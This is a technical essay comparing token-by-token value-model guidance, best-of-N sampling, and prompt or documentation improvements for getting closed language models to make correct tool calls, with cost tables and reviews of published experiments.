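Log-probabilities alone wouldn't solve the problem of hidden reasoning. A reasoning model writes its reasoning before the visible call, so it may already have chosen the function, the dates and the bed type when the call starts. Developers can't read that reasoning in full. OpenAI returns it encrypted when developers need to send it back, and Claude Haiku 5.5 omits the text unless they ask for a summary.

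Suppose the hotel model's reasoning settles on twin beds in 24% of attempts, and the visible call agrees with the reasoning 99.5% of the time. The model still writes "twin" in about 24% of attempts, as in the earlier example without reasoning. But at the position where "twin" could appear, its probability is now either 99.5% or 0.5%, depending on what the reasoning settled on.

A bias of 2 raised the probability of "twin" from 24% to 71% in the model without reasoning. Here, the same bias raises it only from 0.5% to 3.6%, so the overall share of calls for twin beds goes from 24% to 27%. A much larger bias could force the word into the call, but the model would continue from a choice that contradicts its reasoning and might, for instance, add the room code for a double.

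Best-of-N avoids this problem because the model reasons anew for each sample. Eight attempts would include at least one call for twin beds 89% of the time, and the scorer needs to read only the finished calls. How much a model decides before it starts the visible answer must vary with the task, since a long program leaves more to work out during writing than a call with three arguments.

Guiding the model token by token would also make it reason again at each request. It could then decide on a double room after the hotel had already put "twin" in the unfinished call.

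An agent that acts in several steps can also run into restrictions on editing its conversation history. Suppose the hotel's application replaces `reserve_room` with `create_booking` in the history, so that the agent continues as though it had made the right call. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops saved reasoning after such edits and warns that answers can get worse. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the application edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn. Choosing among several proposed actions doesn't require such edits, because the application can keep the chosen action together with the reasoning that led to it.

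### Paying for the prompt at every token

Suppose a prompt with its tool descriptions has 700 tokens and the answer has 60. One ordinary request sends 700 input tokens. Token-by-token guidance needs 60 requests, each containing the prompt and the answer so far, so the total input is

60 · 700 + (0 + 1 + … + 59) = 43,770 tokens

The next table shows what this costs for GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the model launched at $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The calculation assumes that a single request returns all the best-of-N answers and that the prompt is billed once. It leaves out the cost of running the value model or scorer.

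| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 700 | 60 | $2.00 |
| Best-of-8 | 700 | 480 | $6.20 |
| Best-of-16 | 700 | 960 | $11.00 |
| Token-by-token guidance, prompt cached | 43,770 | 60 | $13.80 |
| Best-of-128 | 700 | 7,680 | $78.20 |
| Token-by-token guidance, no caching | 43,770 | 60 | $88.10 |

Under Han and colleagues' formulas, guidance with a small value model can add as little as 5% to the compute for one answer, while best-of-128 multiplies it by at least 128. The ranking reverses at OpenAI's prices, where uncached guidance costs 44 times as much as an ordinary answer and more than best-of-128.

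The formulas assume that a single program generates the whole answer and reuses its work on earlier tokens, so each new token adds little computation. Every request through an interface includes the whole prompt again, so the developer pays for it 60 times. If each request takes half a second, the guest waits 30 seconds for one call.

Prompt caching removes much of the added cost of resending the prompt. The provider stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins the same way. The cached figure in the table is calculated as if OpenAI charges full price for the prompt once, the cached price for it in the other 59 requests, and full price for the growing answer every time. It excludes any surcharge for writing to the cache. Under these assumptions, guidance costs about as much as best-of-20.

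This is a favourable case. Providers often cache only prompts above a minimum length, and 700 tokens may be too few. Longer prompts are more likely to be cached, but they make guidance more expensive relative to best-of-N. For a 10,000-token prompt, cached guidance would cost about $142 per thousand answers, compared with about $97 for best-of-128.

The largest caching discounts don't help token-by-token guidance, because they apply to models that don't return log-probabilities. Cached input costs a twentieth of the normal price on GPT-6.1 Sol and, according to Anthropic, a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1.

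Choosing line by line also becomes less attractive. In the earlier example, four samples for each line of a six-line program produced a correct program 98% of the time. If each line has 10 tokens, this costs $11.10 per thousand programs. For $11.00, the developer could instead sample 16 complete programs in one request, at least one of which would be correct 95% of the time. Sampling complete programs also doesn't require prefill. The figures for both methods assume a perfect judge and no caching.

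Hidden reasoning makes best-of-N more expensive, because developers pay for reasoning tokens as output. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same basic prices as GPT-6 Sol, according to Rojas. If it wrote 200 reasoning tokens before each call, best-of-8 would cost $22.20 per thousand answers instead of $6.20. The hotel may also have to send eight separate requests, because OpenAI documents the option to request several answers at once for Chat Completions, which GPT-6.2 can't use for tool calls.

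### What providers offer instead

OpenAI and Anthropic can both enforce the format of tool calls. OpenAI's strict mode supports only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic recommends its equivalent, strict tool use, to developers who can no longer force Claude to call a tool. Strict tool use doesn't ensure that Claude will call the tool, but it guarantees valid arguments if Claude does.

OpenAI also lets developers write a grammar or a regular expression (a compact pattern for text) for a custom tool's input. Besides preventing malformed calls, a grammar can enforce the order of steps. For a home-search tool, it could require `set_location` on the first line, the choice between buying and renting on the second, and `search()` at the end. A developer who has read the tool's documentation could write these rules in a few lines, whereas Han and colleagues' value model had to learn the order from thousands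 of attempts.

A company can also narrow the format for each request. If the hotel has only twin rooms left on the guest's dates, its application can list "twin" as the only bed type allowed. But changing the tool list during a long conversation can cause an error on Claude Fable 5.2. In September, Anthropic began testing a way to add a tool definition later in the conversation without editing the original list.

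These features do little about wrong values, which account for nearly all of the failed calls in Yu and colleagues' audit. The hotel still needs a scorer for those. It could use OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since October, which uses GPT-6 Luna to give typed answers to as many as 400 questions per request. The hotel could ask whether each proposed call matches the guest's dates and bed type, but it would first have to measure how often the answers are right.

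OpenAI will accept its last fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027 and will run tuned models only until it withdraws their base models. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for training on examples, and only o4-mini for training on rewards.

OpenAI's shutdown date for o4-mini was 23 October 2026, and the date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027. A hotel that trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on the last possible day could expect to use it for about a week. With guidance, the developer keeps the scorer and, if it reads only text, can try it on the next model, though its accuracy may fall if that model makes different mistakes.

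Other providers still sold fine-tuning in May 2026, according to the software company Tessl (2026). Tessl mentions Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, two cloud services for businesses. A company that needs tuned weights can also train an open model.

### Whether providers should publish probabilities

Hiranandani and colleagues ask providers to release full next-token probabilities so that others can adapt their models, though guidance with a value model can work with just the top few.

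Developers also use log-probabilities to decide when to trust an answer. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer described using them to measure confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, and having to remove them when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Someone replied that the restriction dated from o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model.

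Outside researchers find it harder to measure a model's behaviour when the interface doesn't return log-probabilities. Suppose they want to know how often a model would begin a reply with a particular wrong word. If log-probabilities are available and the word is among the top 20, one request is enough. Otherwise they have to count samples, and they need nearly 800 to estimate a 2% chance with a standard error of half a percentage point. It is also harder to check whether a provider has quietly changed a model, since a small shift in probabilities is hard to detect from text.

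The main argument for withholding probabilities is that they make a model easier to copy. A competitor can train its own model to imitate a closed model's answers, and each probability distribution carries more information than the one token drawn from it. The distribution shows which other tokens were likely and how their probabilities compare with that of the chosen token. Visible probabilities might also reveal something about hidden reasoning, because the model computes them after writing that reasoning.

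Providers clearly worry about losing control of that reasoning. Anthropic has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction", and both Anthropic and OpenAI limit what developers can see or reuse. But OpenAI's instructions for moving to GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 don't give a reason for removing log-probabilities, so concern about copying may be only part of the explanation. Log-probabilities are also less useful to most customers once the model has made its main choices in hidden text.

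Withholding token probabilities makes a model less efficient to copy, though competitors can still train on its text. This protects the provider most when the alternative is to publish the whole distribution. There is less reason to withhold the probabilities of the top five tokens in a short tool call, especially if the provider limits how many such requests a customer can make.

In strict mode, the developer supplies a format, and the provider applies it to probabilities that the developer never sees. As a compromise, a provider could similarly run a customer's value model alongside the closed model and return only the finished call. This would remove the 60 separate requests. However, the provider would have to run customers' networks inside its own sampling software, which is much harder than checking a grammar. For a reasoning model, the provider would also have to decide whether the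 value model may read and guide the hidden text.

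## Whether guidance teaches a tool or selects what the model could already do

A slide about the home-search experiment describes it as teaching GPT-3.5 to use new tools. GPT-3.5's weights never changed, so its success rate would have dropped back once the guide was off. But while the guide is on, it might lead the model to correct calls that the model couldn't have produced alone. That would be much more useful than picking out calls that the model already gets right some of the time.

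### What the two claims mean

Guidance selects what the model could already do if it raises the probability of correct tool calls that the base model already makes at a usable rate, and it teaches the tool if the guided model makes correct calls that the base model would practically never make. The usable rate depends on the budget. One correct call in 100 is a reasonable cut-off, since a single request to OpenAI can return up to 128 answers. One in a million is too expensive for anyone who pays for samples.

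Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define a model's capability boundary without a cut-off, as the set of problems it can solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Training expands the boundary if it adds a problem to the set. Taken literally, this definition means that training could never expand the boundary. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, as Cohen and colleagues point out, so a model with unlimited attempts would eventually write any correct call of finite length. In their experiments, Zhai and colleagues reintroduce a cut-off by counting a problem as solvable if at least one of 64 attempts succeeds.

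Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions with a search tool. This changes the model's weights, but the objective is much the same as in guidance. Some questions needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions, including five that the original model had missed. The original solved 77, including one that the trained model missed. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the model could do.

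This evidence is weak. On maths problems, which the training left out, the trained model solved three that the original had not and failed three that the original had solved, so chance alone can produce about as many changes. If the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, and the problem would then look newly solvable after a small improvement.

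By the same standard, the home-search results are evidence that the guide selects programs GPT-3.5 could already write. GPT-3.5 wrote correct programs for 17.4% of requests even without the guide or an example. But this average doesn't show whether the guide also solved requests that GPT-3.5 had almost no chance of solving alone. A researcher could test this by running the guide on requests where 1,000 unguided attempts all fail. The unguided success rate on each of these would probably be below 0.3%. Han and colleagues report no such test.

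### Why guidance might only select

Guidance multiplies the base model's probabilities, so it can't favour a token to which the model gives zero probability. It also scores only a few candidate tokens. The GPT-3.5 experiment used five, so guidance couldn't produce a call that needed any other token, however accurate the guide was. Jiang and colleagues similarly believe that all methods that adapt the parts around a frozen model cost less than training the model but are limited by its abilities.

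Guidance only multiplies the probabilities the model assigns, but the model never rules a token out completely, so guidance can make even a very unlikely token likely. A token with a probability of one in a million gets roughly an even chance if β times its advantage in value is 13.8. But strong guidance also magnifies the value model's mistakes. At β = 13.8, scoring a wrong token 0.1 too high multiplies its odds by four.

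The interface limits guidance to a short list of candidates, whereas a developer who runs an open model can score as many tokens as they like. With prefill, a developer can also insert a token that the model never proposed, but then the developer's program writes that part of the call.

Even when a guide can only choose from a short list of tokens, many small selections can add up to a call that the model would almost never write alone. Suppose a call has 12 points where the model could go wrong, and at each one the correct token is in the top five with a probability of 10%. The model alone gets the whole call right once in a trillion attempts (0.1¹²), so best-of-128 would almost certainly fail. A guide that picks the correct token 98% of the time at each point gets the call right 78% of the time (0.98¹²). By the definition above, this guide teaches the call even though it only selects tokens.

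Huang and colleagues' limit depends on how rare good outputs are. Here, they are one in a trillion among whole calls but one in ten at each decision.

But if that guide, a value model, learns only from the base model's own successes and failures, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment, all 8,000 training attempts will fail, and the guide will learn to predict zero everywhere.

Partial credit makes the problem easier. If the checker reports how many decisions each call got right before its first error, about 800 of the 8,000 attempts get the first decision right, 80 get the first two right, and 8 get the first three right. This may be enough to train a guide for the first two or three decisions. The developer can then collect 8,000 guided attempts, most of which get those decisions right, and use them to train the guide on the next few. Covering all 12 decisions would take about four to six rounds.

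Liu and colleagues train in rounds in a similar way, but their base models already did fairly well at the tasks. It is unclear whether this training works when the base model starts with almost no ability at the task.

A developer can also train the guide on correct calls written by people or scripts. The guide then adds information about the tool that the base model lacks, while the base model interprets the request and writes fluent code. So guidance can teach a call if the base model generates each correct piece reasonably often and the developer has some way to learn which pieces are correct.

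### Three hard cases

Suppose the hotel's booking function has a meaningless name, `fn_83`, and the prompt lists it beside `fn_12` and `fn_57` without descriptions. The model can copy any of the names, so it might choose each a third of the time, and a guide could learn from a few dozen attempts which one makes bookings. If the prompt doesn't list the names, nothing leads the model to put `83` after `fn_`, so `fn_83` will probably never be among the guide's candidates.

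Missing parameter information can be more harmful than meaningless function names. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) hid the names of simple functions and removed their parameter information, but kept their descriptions. GPT-5 scored zero because it kept calling the functions without arguments. Choosing among such calls would not help, and a value model trained on them would have only failures as examples.

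The researchers then let GPT-5 make trial calls, read the error messages and rewrite the documentation. Its score rose to 0.86, compared with 0.95 with perfect documentation. When they also removed the descriptions, the same method reached 0.80. The method took two to four rounds of rewriting on average and never used the correct answers. Error messages can provide more information than a pass-or-fail reward, such as which argument is missing.

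Guidance is best suited to learning an undocumented rule of order. If a home search tool requires the location before the price but the documentation omits the rule, the model will still put the location first some of the time, and the value model can learn from the failures that the other order doesn't work. A hidden extra step is harder to learn. A messaging service may require the user to create a topic before sending anything. A model that has never encountered topics will rarely propose creating one, so guidance will rarely have that step to promote.

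In both situations, a developer who reads 20 failed programs and their error messages may spot the rule and can then add it to the prompt in one sentence.

Suppose a tool takes a booking code as an argument, and the model must compute the code's last two digits, which equal the remainder when the rest of the code is divided by 97. A model that doesn't know the rule will guess, giving each of the 97 possible endings a probability of about 1%. If the tokeniser treats the two digits as one token, a list of 20 candidates contains the right one only about 21% of the time.

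Even with all 97 candidates, the value model would have to do the division to recognise the right one. A small network is unlikely to learn this from 8,000 attempts, of which only about 80 would succeed. If the hotel knows the rule, its program can compute the digits and add them to the call. A current reasoning model could probably also do the division if the prompt explained the rule.

### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

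In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) created a new tool by renaming 200 Google Cloud commands. For example, `gcloud compute create` became `llmvm compute make`. They then gave GPT-3.5 a set of 50 questions that each needed at least two commands. Without help, its average F1 was 0.13, mostly from ordinary Linux commands it already knew. The score rose to 0.19 with the best set of worked examples and to 0.45 with documentation alone. Adding examples to the documentation lowered the score slightly.

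In home search, by contrast, the documentation was already in the prompt and a single example added 45 points. The difference is probably due to the size of the tools. One example can show how a tool's 15 functions fit together, but a handful of examples can't cover 200 commands.

Documentation is often poor, so other researchers have used trial calls to improve the prompt. In *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a language model invents requests for a tool, tries to fulfil them and learns from the responses. For each new request, the researchers add the eight most similar trials to the prompt as examples. This raised GPT-4's score from 60.8% to 76.3% on 50 public tools. The test requests came from the same invented pool as the examples, so the gain might be smaller for real users' requests.

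*PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order, first finding a call that works and then writing a request that the call would answer. It favours requests that the model gets wrong, and uses them as examples and to test rewrites of the documentation. When the researchers deleted half of the parameter descriptions in a set of Berkeley function-calling tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 77.8%. Trial calls raised this to 87.3%, about the same as its score with all the descriptions and no trial calls. GPT-4o, which started higher, rose from 88.7% to 91.6%.

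Lee and colleagues' renaming works in the opposite direction to guidance, by changing the tool's names to be closer to what the model already tends to generate. They renamed tools only for small open models and used closed ones for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tool 83.3% of the time with the original names, against 68.6% for the best small model with renamed tools, so renaming may help closed models less.

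Trial calls have to be repeated for every new tool. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a model to rewrite descriptions. They gradually reduce the information it gets from trial calls during training, until it can work from the original description and parameter list alone. In one example, the model inferred from a parameter's name that a latitude must be between −90 and 90.

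On tools absent from training, the trained rewriter's descriptions raised GPT-4.1's success rate on multi-step requests from 33.5% to 44.6%. With descriptions from a language model that was simply asked to follow general documentation guidelines, GPT-4.1 reached 41.5%, so most of the gain needed no special training. On single-step requests, the guideline-based descriptions did slightly better than the trained rewriter's.

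All these methods prepare text in advance. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead train a small open model to write advice to the closed model for each request. They train this adviser by reinforcement learning on the closed model's results, so what it learns is stored in its weights, much as in a value model. But its output is text, so it needs no log-probabilities and can name a function that the closed model would never have proposed.

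GEPA, the method used for comparison, is a prompt optimiser that repeatedly revises one fixed prompt after reviewing the model's attempts. The first two rows show the models used in training, and the others show newer models given advice by the same advisers.

| Task | Model | Alone | With GEPA | With trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations (accuracy) | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
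| Translation from Kalamang (text similarity) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| Tax calculations (accuracy) | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | | 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang (text similarity) | GPT-5 | 46.2 | | 47.8 |

The gain on the tax test was large, but the test had only 25 cases. The prompt already contained the full filing instructions, so the adviser probably helped by pointing to rules the model tended to overlook. Other tests required information the model couldn't have had, such as the reading level each named user preferred. With the adviser, GPT-4o mini matched that level 99.6% of the time. On competition maths, the adviser made no significant difference, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it had nothing useful to learn there.

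Only one of their tasks involved tools, and it measured efficiency. With advice, Gemini 3 Pro fixed software bugs in 26.3 steps on average instead of 31.7, a 17% reduction, without fixing fewer of them. The abstract gives a 24.6% reduction for this model, but that figure matches the results for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Researchers have rarely combined a better prompt with guidance. One exception is the GPT-3.5 home-search test, where the guide helped more when the prompt included a worked example. Lee and colleagues found that renaming and constrained generation also worked well together on small models. Nobody appears to have guided a closed model after improving the tool's documentation through trial calls.

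A developer who wants to use both a prompt and a guide should finish the prompt before training the guide. Changing the prompt changes what the base model writes, so a value model trained on attempts under the old prompt may be inaccurate on attempts under the new one.

### What is left for guidance

Guidance can add little to current models' performance on simple, well-documented tools. In Hallinan and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 0.95 with perfect documentation, so a perfect guide could add at most five points. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, better tool descriptions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on a Berkeley function-calling benchmark by at most 1.4 points.

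Harder tasks leave far more room for improvement. The best listed model still fails almost half of τ³-Bench's banking tasks, and GPT-5.2 failed most of them even when given exactly the right documents. A scorer that chooses among proposed actions might help if the model sometimes proposes the right one, but there appears to be no published test of this with the newest models.

A scorer that guides sampling may need to judge more than tool calls. Zhai and colleagues found that their trained model improved mainly in how it used the information it retrieved, and less in what it searched for. A scorer that judged only the searches would have missed most of that improvement.

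Guidance may also suit knowledge that comes from many noisy results. In one of Hallinan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 plays chess by choosing among three engines of different strengths, without being told which is which. It always chose the strongest engine when given perfect documentation, but only 29.1% of the time when the documentation was based on its own games, which is worse than choosing at random. A scorer could learn which engine is strongest by comparing average results from games that each used a single engine.

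But once the developer knows which engine is best, they can put that in the prompt too. A trained guide is more useful when the lesson depends on so many details of the request that it can't be stated briefly. A trained adviser is also an alternative in that situation, and it works with models that return only text.

### New tools and new models

Han and colleagues tested whether their value model worked beyond its training data, but only for chat. They trained it on one collection of conversations and tested it on MT-Bench, a separate set of questions whose answers a language model grades out of 10. Guidance raised the score from 3.38 to 4.29, while fine-tuning with DPO reached 3.91. Good answers have much in common across chat datasets, but two booking systems may have quite different rules, so a value model trained on one could easily favour the wrong call on the other.

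The best evidence of transfer between tools comes from methods that use general patterns. Guo and colleagues' rewriter worked on 4,585 unseen tools after training on 991, because the same kinds of detail, such as valid formats and when not to use a function, matter in most descriptions. A value model could probably learn similar patterns if it trained on hundreds of tools and received each one's documentation as input. The home-search guide trained on one tool, so its training didn't require it to learn what tools have in common.

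A guide can misjudge calls when it is moved to the provider's next model. The tool's rules stay the same, but value is defined by how the base model would finish the call. For example, the hotel's old model usually failed after starting with the number of nights. If the new model usually succeeds from there, the old guide will still steer it away from a good opening. This does little harm when another opening works just as well. The greater risk is that the new model writes correct calls in a style missing from the guide's training data, and the guide scores them badly.

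A scorer that checks only whether the call is correct so far should transfer better, because its labels don't depend on which model writes the rest. Results from other tasks are mixed. Mudgal and colleagues' value model transferred to larger models in the same family, but Sun and colleagues' adapter barely helped other models with grade-school maths.

Asawa and colleagues' advisers helped newer models, but by different amounts. On taxes, the gain grew from 12 points with GPT-4.1 mini to 18 with GPT-5.2. On translation, it shrank from 12.7 points with GPT-4o mini to 1.6 with GPT-5, which translated about as well without advice as GPT-4o mini did with it. A hotel that changes models should first test the new one without a guide, because it may no longer make the mistakes the guide was trained to correct.
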